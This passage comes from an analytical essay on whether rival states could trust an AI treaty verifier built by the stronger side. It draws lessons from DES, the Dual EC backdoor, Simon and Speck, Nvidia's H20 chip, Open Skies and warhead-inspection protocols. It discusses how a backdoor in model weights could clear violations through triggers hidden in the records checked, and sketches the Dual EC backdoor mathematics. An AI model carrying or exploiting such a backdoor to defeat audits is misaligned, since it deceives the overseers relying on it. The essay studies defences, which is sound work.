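A and B may adopt a verifier under one capability gap and rely on it under another. If they keep the verifier's weights unchanged, time helps B in one way, because any backdoor in them is only as well hidden as A could make it at adoption, while B's auditors keep improving. With a seven-month lag, B's models would reach A's present general level in about seven months, even if A stayed just as far ahead. B could then audit the old verifier again with better tools, and A would have to consider this when deciding whether to plant a backdoor.

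**If the gap widens**, the danger comes when the states replace the verifier. They will eventually have to do this, because methods of training AI change and an old model may not recognize new methods. Suppose B's *d* was 0.8 for the first verifier and is 0.6 for its replacement. If B starts with a 30% suspicion that each has a backdoor, a clean audit lowers that to 8% for the first verifier and 15% for the replacement. B would accept the first verifier but refuse the replacement.

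A clean first audit gives B only a weak reason to be less suspicious of A later, because A's temptation to plant a backdoor grows as its chance of being caught falls. Keeping the old verifier is also risky, since A's experts may find exploitable accidental weaknesses in it as they improve.

**If the gap closes**, B becomes a better auditor, but a breach may leave less time to respond. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Symmetry may therefore not always make agreement easier.

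Gan finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain over time even if the visible gap stays the same. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after 24 months the follower in the main example could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either state.

These time limits depend on assumed payoffs and costs, and inequality can also shorten them. If the leader would end a renewed race with 55% of the power at stake instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and the limit falls from about 19 months to 11.

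**If the gap reverses**, A becomes the state that can't be sure of its audits. B might discover a backdoor that A planted years earlier, or find accidental flaws in an honest verifier and exploit them against A. Daley adds that a host has to consider what a rival with better systems could later infer from stored data, so A would want proof from the start that the verifier keeps no data. A leader that thinks it will probably become the weaker side has more reason to accept limits early and to help design a verifier that the weaker side can trust.

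## What happened when states were offered technology they could not fully check?

No government has yet had to decide whether to accept an AI verifier built by a rival. But governments, standards bodies and companies have had to decide whether to rely on American ciphers and computer chips that they could not fully check. Three of the best-documented cases involve the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and also advises on the design of American ones. A fourth involves the American chipmaker Nvidia. Not all of the people deciding were rivals of the United States, and some were Americans, but like B they had to judge the work of someone who knew more than they did. In these cases, a backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets someone read encrypted messages or control a chip.

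### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. This led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. The NSA had given IBM technical advice, and many people suspected a trapdoor.

An obvious place to hide one was in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. DES passes data through these tables sixteen times, and they are its only nonlinear part, so badly chosen tables would make the whole cipher easy to break. Anyone could read the tables, but outsiders couldn't tell why IBM had chosen those entries.

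One of the designers, Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. By 1974 the IBM team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes each message with the key using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, and the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two messages:

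(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The attacker can therefore follow the difference into a table without knowing the key. If an input difference usually produces the same output difference, the attacker can predict what happens over many rounds and work back to the key. Each input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and IBM chose tables in which at most eight of those pairs give the same output difference. Each table the difference passes through therefore cuts the chance of a correct prediction to a quarter of what it was, or less.

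IBM kept this secret after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography. Two academics, Biham and Shamir, began work on the attack independently in 1988 and described it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. Against DES it needs about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the machine under attack, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. He was defending his own work, but by then other cryptographers could test his claims. Outsiders had been unable to see how strong the tables were, and took about fifteen years to find out. Coppersmith credits IBM's team with the design, so his account doesn't show that the NSA improved the tables.

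The shortened key did make DES weaker. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, and someone with enough hardware can try them all. The design criteria for the tables don't explain why the key was so short, and critics suspected that the NSA wanted one it could search. But outsiders could see this weakness. The academic cryptographers Diffie and Hellman analysed a key-searching machine in the mid-1970s, and May's *Cyphernomicon*, an informal guide from the 1990s, mentions a later design that could find a key in days. Users could also fix the problem themselves by encrypting three times with two different keys, which raises the number of combinations to about 5 × 10^33.

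The NSA's greater knowledge therefore mattered a great deal for the tables but much less for the key. DES could also be worth using even for someone who suspected that the NSA could read the messages. A bank that wanted to stop thieves from emptying its cash machines would lose little if that suspicion were right, but a foreign ministry could lose a lot.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers, and computers produce most of them with an algorithm that expands a small amount of true randomness. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved four such algorithms. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA, although the standard didn't say so. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history.

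Dual EC keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to work back from *sP* to *s*. At each step the algorithm calculates its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From a single output they can recover *sQ*, and then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

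This gives them the next secret number and lets them predict later outputs. (The algorithm drops 16 bits of each output, so they have to try up to 65,536 possibilities.)

Such a *d* always exists, so the danger depends on whether anyone knows it. A designer would know *d* if they had calculated *Q* from a secret number, but not if they had picked *Q* at random. Nobody can tell from *Q* alone which method the designer used.

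Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this problem at a conference in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They replaced *Q* with a point whose secret number they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the algorithm's internal state. They couldn't do this with the official *Q*, and they wrote that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally planting a backdoor. With some of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, B could likewise show that a model must have a weak spot but not that A knew where it was.

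NIST could have removed most of the doubt by generating a new *Q* through a public procedure that left little room for a secret number. NIST cryptographer John Kelsey had asked where *Q* came from as early as October 2004. A colleague from industry replied that *Q* was essentially the public half of a random key pair, and that the NSA had rejected a more open method and forbidden him to discuss it in public. The NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST kept the NSA's points and told users how to generate their own, but it recommended against doing so and wouldn't certify products that used user-generated points.

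After the 2007 presentation, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicly advised against using Dual EC under any circumstances. He wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness could only be called a backdoor. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and left the algorithm in the standard.

There was also a capability gap inside the American government, where NIST was relying on the NSA, the agency it needed to check. In his notes on a draft, NIST's Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" beside a passage on algorithms of this type, and asked for help from people including "one of the NSA guys".

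The algorithm also spread abroad. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had drafted its own standard for generating random numbers, and 19 of the 24 countries voting had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included the algorithm.

By the end of 2007 most public cryptographers thought Dual EC was dead, according to Bernstein and colleagues, but dozens of commercial software libraries offered it. The company RSA Security had made it the default in one of its products. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

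Bernstein, his colleagues and other researchers then tested whether the backdoor was practical. They put points whose secret number they knew into four software libraries and attacked encrypted web connections. The attack took a small cluster of computers a few seconds in the easiest cases and about three hours in one of the harder ones. A month after they posted the results, Richard George, a former NSA official, said at a conference that nobody had managed such a demonstration. He also said that the NSA had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and had expected everyone else to avoid it because it was ugly and slow, but this doesn't explain the payment to RSA.

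NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the reports appeared. It dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance the following April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and completed the removal in June 2015 (NIST, 2015), nearly eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's presentation. No outsider has produced the NSA's secret number, and the evidence that changed NIST's position came from leaked documents.

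A weakness planted by one state can end up serving someone else. Others besides the NSA could exploit the backdoor in Dual EC, which Juniper's network firewalls used. An unknown intruder made the firewalls' encryption breakable just by replacing a few constants in the software.

### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, three months before those reports, the NSA published two new ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, which it later tried to add to an ISO standard. No one had found a flaw that broke either cipher, but experts from several countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted them. In the first round of comments in 2015, Russia supported the proposal while Germany and Norway opposed it, so countries did not divide according to their usual alliances.

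The delegates could read both algorithms in full, and academics had already spent years trying to break them. But ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* points out that the NSA published neither a security analysis nor an explanation of the designs, both of which cryptographers expect with a new cipher.

Much of the dispute was about security margins. Simon and Speck repeat a simple operation many times, and each repetition, or round, makes an attack harder. The security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack does not reach. In 2017 the NSA's designers wrote that the margins averaged about 30% and never fell below 25%. Delegates who combined figures from the same document got 12.5% to 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for any version of Speck. The designers replied that critics had misread a very cautious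 upper bound, and halved one of the figures for Simon.

A thin margin is safe if the public already knows the best attacks. With DES, the NSA had known of a powerful attack many years before academics published it, so the delegates asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later found, and whether it knew of any others. The NSA's representatives refused to answer either question.

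Other conduct made matters worse. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the proposal's editors, so they were in charge of answering objections to their own work. One of them argued in 2015 that providing a design rationale was not the designers' job. The NSA published one in 2017, but opponents found that its security section mostly cited outside research. These details come from delegates who opposed the ciphers, and the designers might describe the meetings differently.

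Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, defended the ciphers. He said that the agency's experts had analysed them in detail for several years, that researchers around the world had studied them since 2014, and that their security was solid. Delegates recall that an NSA representative raised Dual EC herself at a 2015 meeting, called it the elephant in the room, and said that the agency had apologized and it was time to move on. As a concession, the designers withdrew every version with a block size below 128 bits. These included some weaker versions, but they were also the ones that best showed the ciphers' efficiency.

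National delegations voted on the proposal three times in 2017 and early 2018. A majority supported it each time, by 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8, but only the second vote reached the required two-thirds. Another 26 countries abstained in the first vote. Many national bodies don't have the experts to assess every proposal, so they abstain or approve by default. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four to continue it, and four abstained. The working group attributed the decision to a lack of confidence and the designers' refusal to disclose more, and recorded that it was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

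Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium at that meeting according to Tech Monitor, said that spy agencies had no place in civilian standards work. He added that Russian and Chinese participants were much more cooperative in addressing concerns.

No evidence of a backdoor in Simon or Speck has emerged. One part of ISO rejected the ciphers, but within a year another part accepted them for use in radio tags. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reported that ISO published standards for that use of both ciphers in November 2018. According to the standards catalogue Genorma, the Simon standard came from a committee on identification and data-capture technology, which confirmed it in April 2024.

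### Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. The US government restricted sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip and hand over supporting documents.

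The regulator said it summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, linked the summons to a bill Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May that would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips. A social media account linked to state television then claimed that hardware backdoors could let someone switch off the H20 remotely (Điện tử Ứng dụng, *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*).

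An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). The regulator has not published any technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but Nvidia could not easily prove that there wasn't one, because tampering with a chip is hard to detect.

A later Nvidia project made the worry about tracking more reasonable, though it didn't show that the H20 had a backdoor. In December 2025 Nvidia was developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia planned to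 offer the software first for newer chips, and customers would have to install it themselves.

American companies gave mixed accounts of whether they could meet the bill's requirements. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could certainly meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had never put it in writing.

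On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). On 3 December Congress was still considering a requirement for location trackers, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The bill would let officials locate diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter proposal for next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before operating. Whoever controlled the licences could stop the chips from working, which is close to the fear the Chinese regulator expressed in 2025.

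The United States has offered China better chips, and China has bought few of them. President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in December 2025, and American chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 chips of this class to Chinese buyers. But Nvidia is selling China only small numbers of H200s, and Beijing has been slow to let companies buy them, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Security fears may be part of the reason, but Beijing also wants its own chipmakers to grow.

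### Why some offers succeeded and others failed

Inspection alone did not settle any of the four cases. Outsiders accepted DES without being able to judge its tables. Cryptographers found the weakness in Dual EC by 2007, but the algorithm stayed in use for years, and NIST kept it until after the leaks. ISO's experts found no break in Simon or Speck and still rejected them. These cases are famous because they were controversial, so they can't show how often states accept foreign technology without trouble.

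The NSA's reputation mattered a great deal. ISO accepted Dual EC in 2005 and rejected Simon and Speck in 2018, and there is no reason to think its experts had become worse at examining ciphers. In the earlier model of refusal, the more suspicious B is, the better its auditors must be for it to accept, so a scandal can lead B to refuse even if its auditors' skill stays the same. B's suspicion of a verifier would depend partly on what A's intelligence agencies had done elsewhere, which A's engineers could do little about.

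Explaining a design can win trust, but a refusal to explain is hard to interpret. The NSA was secretive about DES, where it hid a strength, and about Dual EC, where it apparently hid a weakness, so its silence about Simon and Speck could have meant either. An honest A might likewise refuse to explain how it had protected a verifier model, because the explanation could reveal attacks that B didn't know.

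ISO and NIST also had alternatives, which A and B might not. ISO lost little by rejecting Simon and Speck because it had already standardized two other ciphers for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA. NIST could drop Dual EC because its standard contained three other options. If A and B have only one candidate for a shared verifier, refusing it could mean having no agreement. That gives B a reason to accept more risk than ISO's delegates did, and gives both states a reason to develop more than one candidate.

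### Open design competitions

Cryptographers have responded to distrust by holding open competitions. In 1997 NIST invited people from any country to propose a replacement for DES. It accepted 15 candidates, published them with their designers' explanations, and let anyone attack them. In 2000 it chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST later held a similar competition for cryptography on small devices, the purpose for which the NSA had designed Simon and Speck, and chose a winner in 2023.

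A competition helps people who can't judge a cipher themselves, because each team gains by exposing flaws in the others' designs. Entrants must also explain their designs when they submit them, so outsiders don't have to spend years asking for an explanation. The AES designers built their cipher's table from a published formula, which leaves much less room for a hidden choice than DES's unexplained tables did.

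But a competition reveals only the attacks that participants know and are willing to publish. An intelligence agency with a better attack could say nothing and let a vulnerable design win. A competition would make it harder for A to plant a weakness, but A could still exploit an accidental one that only its experts had noticed.

A competition for AI verifiers would also be harder to hold. A small team can design a cipher, but training a capable model takes a lot of computing power. Few teams could enter, and many of them would come from A or B. The entrants would have about as much trouble finding backdoors in one another's models as B would have in A's.

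### Ciphers, chips and weights

The biggest difference between a cipher and a model is how much of it the designer can explain. Simon and Speck's designers could have given a reason for every constant and for the number of rounds. In Dual EC, suspicion centred on the origin of one point. Even an honest A couldn't give a reason for each of a model's weights, because they come out of training. It could publish the training data, code and random numbers, but B would then have to check how the training produced the weights. ISO's demand for a design rationale therefore has no exact equivalent for a verifier.

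Ciphers also benefit from years of public attempts to break them. Banks, companies and governments use the same standard, so many researchers have reason to study it. A verifier might have only two users, and they would probably replace it within a few years. Even if both states published the weights, perhaps few outsiders would study them for as long as academics studied DES.

Chips are harder to check than weights in one respect. Inspecting the inside of a chip can destroy it, and another chip from the same factory might be different. By contrast, B can examine an exact copy of the weights the verifier will use.

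Chinese regulators worried that the H20 could contain a tracking or shutdown function. Such a function needs a signal to or from the outside world, which an operator may be able to block by isolating the machine. But isolating a shared verifier would not stop a clearing backdoor, because its trigger arrives inside the records the verifier checks.

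## How did arms control treaties deal with unequal monitoring equipment?

Arms control negotiators have often had to agree on monitoring equipment that one side understood better than the other. They could usually set conditions before anyone used the equipment, unlike the governments that were offered American ciphers and chips. They limited its performance, kept its design simple and let each side examine it. In one research project, a state without nuclear weapons helped build a device for inspecting them.

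### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to observe military forces. President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but Soviet leaders rejected them as legalized espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 24 states signed the treaty in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and had 34 members by 2016.

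The United States and Russia had spy satellites, while most other members of the Open Skies Treaty had none. To let everyone take part, the negotiators agreed that all sensors must use off-the-shelf technology available to every member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*. John Hawes, who represented the United States at the talks, said the treaty gave each state a direct part in observation "regardless of size or level of technological development".

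The treaty also limits how much detail each type of sensor may show. A ground resolution of 30 centimetres means, roughly, that the sensor can't distinguish objects closer together than that.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres |
| Radar | 3 metres |

The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2016 that these sensors can collect basic information about forces, factories and airports but not detailed technical intelligence.

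A camera shows more detail the lower it flies, so experts from the member states work out a minimum height for each camera. For example, a camera that resolves 20 centimetres from 1,000 metres will resolve about 30 centimetres from 1,500 metres, and the crew may not use it below 1,500 metres. A state with a better camera has to fly higher, so its pictures are no sharper.

Before using a new sensor, a state must send technical data to all the other members, demonstrate the sensor and let their experts examine the aircraft and the equipment that processes the images. Every member taking part has to approve. During a mission, the host's representatives travel on board, and inspectors check that covers on the camera windows have stayed in place on the way there. The host receives a copy of the images, and other members can buy one. (States that monitor nuclear tests share seismic data in a similar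 way.)

Soviet negotiators had wanted more protection against hidden sensors. In 1991 they agreed to open the whole country only if flights over it used Soviet aircraft and sensors. The other states preferred their own aircraft but accepted the compromise. By 2016 the observing state usually supplied the aircraft, so hosts had to rely on certification and inspection.

### Russia's digital cameras

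Russia was the first member to replace film with digital cameras, which tested whether a limit on resolution was enough to keep the members equal. Members had already been discussing digital imaging since 2007 because film cameras were becoming unreliable and expensive to maintain.

In September 2013, only the American experts refused to approve a digital camera on Russia's An-30B aircraft, and they gave no reason, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). The United States consented about eight months later. All the treaty's members had certified the equipment by June 2014, according to *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

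A louder dispute began in February 2016, when Russia applied to put a digital camera on the Tu-154 it used for flights over the United States. Two days later Admiral Cecil Haney, head of US Strategic Command, told a congressional subcommittee that he worried about other countries learning more about America's critical infrastructure. He also argued that better cameras would help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites. In March Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that digital techniques gave Russia "a significant advantage", citing the amount of data it could collect and what it could do with the images afterwards.

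Defenders of the treaty replied that the 30-centimetre limit applied to digital cameras as well as film. According to Brookings, officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the Russian sensors were within the treaty's scope and added no new capabilities. A Stimson Center commentary noted that anyone could buy satellite images with 25-centimetre resolution. It also blamed the Pentagon for the American lag, because officials were told to upgrade in 2012 but did not invite proposals until 2015, although the cost was perhaps $45 million.

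This works better as a reply to Haney than to Stewart. A limit on resolution restricts the detail in each picture, but not how many pictures a state takes or how well its computers can combine and search them. A state with better AI could learn more than its rival from the same images. The host at least has its own copy, so it knows which images the other side has.

Russia got approval to use digital cameras on Open Skies flights. In June 2016, 64 experts from 22 member states inspected the aircraft on the ground and tested the cameras in flight, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. Russian officials announced that the experts had confirmed full compliance, according to Sputnik's *Russia First to Adopt Digital Cameras on Open Skies Flights* (2016).

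The Open Skies Treaty's unanimity requirement means that no state has to accept equipment it distrusts, but it also lets one state delay equipment that meets the rules. In September 2018, the United States again cast the only vote against certifying a Russian Tu-214, whose camera members had already approved for two other planes. Eight days later it said it would certify the aircraft after all (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

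### The American and Russian withdrawals

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. Equipment was probably at most a minor cause. The main American complaints were about access. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres and restricted flights near Georgia's breakaway regions. Russia complained about American limits on flights over Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also accused Russia of photographing infrastructure to target it with missiles, but he objected more to what Russia photographed than to its cameras.

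The treaty was least useful to the states with the best technology. When disputes stopped all flights in 2018, Senator Bob Corker said that the United States could live without the data but that 32 other countries had no comparable alternative. The United States could therefore leave without losing much intelligence. A might likewise abandon a shared verifier if it could learn enough about B's AI programme by other means.

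Equal rights also gave Russia less than they seemed to. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that NATO members could share their images of Russia, while Russia could not get images of NATO countries from anyone else because those countries did not fly over each other. The American withdrawal made this worse for Russia because it could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia.

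### Choosing equipment at random

Equipment for examining nuclear warheads raises a harder problem, because the host can't give the inspector a copy of the measurements. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. If the host goes last, it could alter the equipment to give a false result, and if the inspector goes last, it could add something that records secrets.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around this at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory:

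1. The two sides design the system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host examines several copies and certifies that they will not leak its secrets.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. The two sides store any remaining copies under joint seal.
4. The inspector examines the copies it has taken home in any way it likes.
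5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The inspector never gets private access to the copy that measures the warhead, and the copies it takes home have never measured one.

Suppose the host makes ten copies and secretly alters *t* of them, and the inspector uses one and takes three home. If the inspector can recognize any altered copy it examines, the host succeeds only when the copy in use is altered and the other three are not. The chance of this is

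(*t*/10) × C(10 − *t*, 3)/C(9, 3),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The host does best by altering two copies, which gives it a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance of being caught. If it alters all ten, the inspector is certain to catch it.

But if the inspector can't recognize an altered copy, the host can alter all ten without being caught. Random selection therefore makes a competent examination more useful but can't replace it. It doesn't help with an AI model, because every copy has the same weights.

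MacArthur and colleagues consider only states that are committed to the agreement, which leaves out the case B fears most. They expect a host to show restraint because it will soon be the inspector, but this incentive is weaker if only one side can tamper without being caught. They also acknowledge that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive. Testing at the host's site is difficult too, because a realistic test needs several kilograms of nuclear material, and the host would probably know which test sample was in the machine.

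### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Another approach divides the equipment so that each side supplies the part it most needs to trust. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Sandia in which the host provides the hardware that processes the secret measurements, and the inspector provides the firmware, the built-in software that controls that hardware. This "red side" sends only a non-secret result to the "black side", which communicates with the user. Each state brings its own black side.

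The host can then be more confident that the hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector can be more confident that the firmware calculates the right result. Each still has to check the other's contribution, since the inspector's firmware could hide secrets in the result and the host's hardware could run the firmware incorrectly. Brotz and colleagues present this as a new design concept, so it has no record of use under a treaty.

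The AI equivalent would be for the host to supply the computer and the inspector to supply the model. B would read A's records with a model B had trained itself, so it would not have to worry that A had trained in a backdoor that made the model clear A of violations. A would have to check B's model for leaks and false accusations, and A is better at auditing than B. However, A would need a copy of the weights to do this, and could also use the copy to practise attacks on the model. B's model would also probably be less capable than A's.

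When B was the host, A's model would read B's records, so B would still have to look for an accusing backdoor. The arrangement would remove the backdoor that is hardest for B to defend against but leave one that could also do serious damage. It would also replace the shared verifier with two models, and the states might disagree about whether both applied the rules the same way.

### The UK-Norway project

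In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research between a state with nuclear weapons and one without on verifying warhead dismantlement. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described the information barrier they designed. A detector measures gamma radiation from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares the result with the host's declaration. The unit shows a green light if they match and a red light if they don't, then deletes the data.

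Each country built a prototype from the shared design, using standard commercial electronics. Before use, the inspector could ask the host to replace a module and could then take the original away to examine it. Norway could contribute as an equal because the work required expertise in radiation and electronics but no secret knowledge of warheads.

In a 2009 exercise to test prototypes of the barrier, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector. The "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The barrier gave the expected result all four times the inspectors used it, and both teams said they were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

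The evidence did not fully support that confidence. The teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment, and none of their measurements could show that the object was the declared weapon. Relations between hosts and inspectors also grew friendlier during the week. In a 2010 exercise, the organizers told the host to put security first and only respond to requests. The inspectors left with an incomplete understanding of the site and could not work out a suitable inspection strategy.

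Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) distinguishes trust from confidence. In a related study, King's College London defined trust as a belief about another party's motives and confidence as a judgement based on evidence. The two governments concluded that verification must produce high confidence however much the states trust each other. They also warned that people who work together may mistake their trust in each other for confidence in the process. B's engineers could make the same mistake after months of building a verifier with A's.

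The researchers later adapted the barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade, tested it on real samples in Scotland in 2012 and improved its accuracy. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to authenticate. The governments stressed in 2015 that the barrier was a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection. They thought joint design could help build confidence, but described authentication as elaborate and time-consuming, even for a device whose only output was a coloured light.

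The project shows that a less experienced state can help build inspection equipment, but because Britain and Norway are close allies, it is weaker evidence that a rival would accept the result.

### CargoScan

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over CargoScan, an American X-ray machine at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. The plant could still make SS-25 missiles, but the INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which was also associated with the plant. CargoScan X-rayed closed railcars as they left and measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

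The two governments agreed on requirements and installation procedures for the X-ray machine in December 1989, and the Americans had it ready in early 1990. But Soviet officials objected to its storage of data on magnetic tape, its operating procedures and the safety of its X-rays. Votkinsk was one of the country's most important secret factories, and The Moscow Times (2015) reports that the Soviets were still getting used to having 30 Americans living at its gate.

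On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile arrived at the exit, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans kept the railcar under observation for eight days. On 9 March Soviet officials moved it out after letting the inspectors open the missile's canister and look inside. Two more railcars left that day without a scan, although inspectors examined them by hand.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. American officials feared that critics would use the episode and another dispute to attack new arms treaties, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Experts from both governments spent five days in Votkinsk going through the machine and its procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan work as intended, and it was operating by the end of March, according to the same history on the Federation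 of American Scientists site.

The experts could settle the matter quickly because CargoScan had a narrow task. They could discuss and change what it recorded and how it worked without affecting the measurements the treaty required. The inspectors could also open a canister as a fallback. The equivalent with a shared verifier would be to open the host's secret records.

### Which conditions an AI verifier lacks

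Members of the Open Skies treaty could cap camera resolution because experts can measure it directly. Restricting a shared verifier to a two-word answer similarly protects the host's secrets. No comparable limit protects the inspector, because capping a model's general ability does not remove a backdoor.

Chambers (2020), a British official, calls for "simple, and therefore trustable, technologies" in the slides *Technical Challenges in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. MacArthur and colleagues likewise recommend minimal functionality and would ban "black boxes", parts of the system that the other side does not fully understand. A large AI model would fail that test because neither state would fully understand it. The states could still apply the rule to the equipment around the model, such as the output filter.

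**Early participation** would be the easiest condition to meet with an AI verifier. B's engineers could join the project at the start, as Norway's did. But Norway could build its own prototype because its experts understood the design. B's engineers could watch every step of training and still not know what the finished weights would do. They would at least learn which data and random numbers went into the model, which they could not work out from the weights alone.

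## Which procedures demand less skill of the weaker side?

Some procedures rely on tasks B can do itself, such as counting or choosing at random, rather than on its skill at finding backdoors. They protect B well against leaks and against false reports of what ran on A's computers. None of them lets B confirm that a verifier from A is free of a clearing backdoor, though B can depend less on A's model by running its own alongside it. The test for each procedure is what B must still be able to do without A's help.

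### The warhead protocol

The clearest example of chance replacing skill comes from nuclear disarmament. A host wants to prove that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. An information barrier would measure the warhead and hide the measurement, so both sides would have to trust its electronics. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a method that never records the secret. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing anything else.

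A workshop paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains the idea with marbles. The host has two cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, but won't say how many. Suppose the number is 40. The host privately puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. Each holds 100, as the inspector expected, so the count reveals nothing about how many marbles were in each cup.

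If the cups really hold 40 and 30, the host can prepare buckets of 60 and 70 so that both totals come to 100, but it must do so before the inspector chooses which cup goes into which bucket. Half the time, the inspector will pour each cup into the wrong bucket and count 110 and 90. Over five rounds, the inspector has a 97% chance of catching a cheating host. A failed count also reveals that the cups differ by ten, so a host that cheats puts its secrets at risk.

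With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles:

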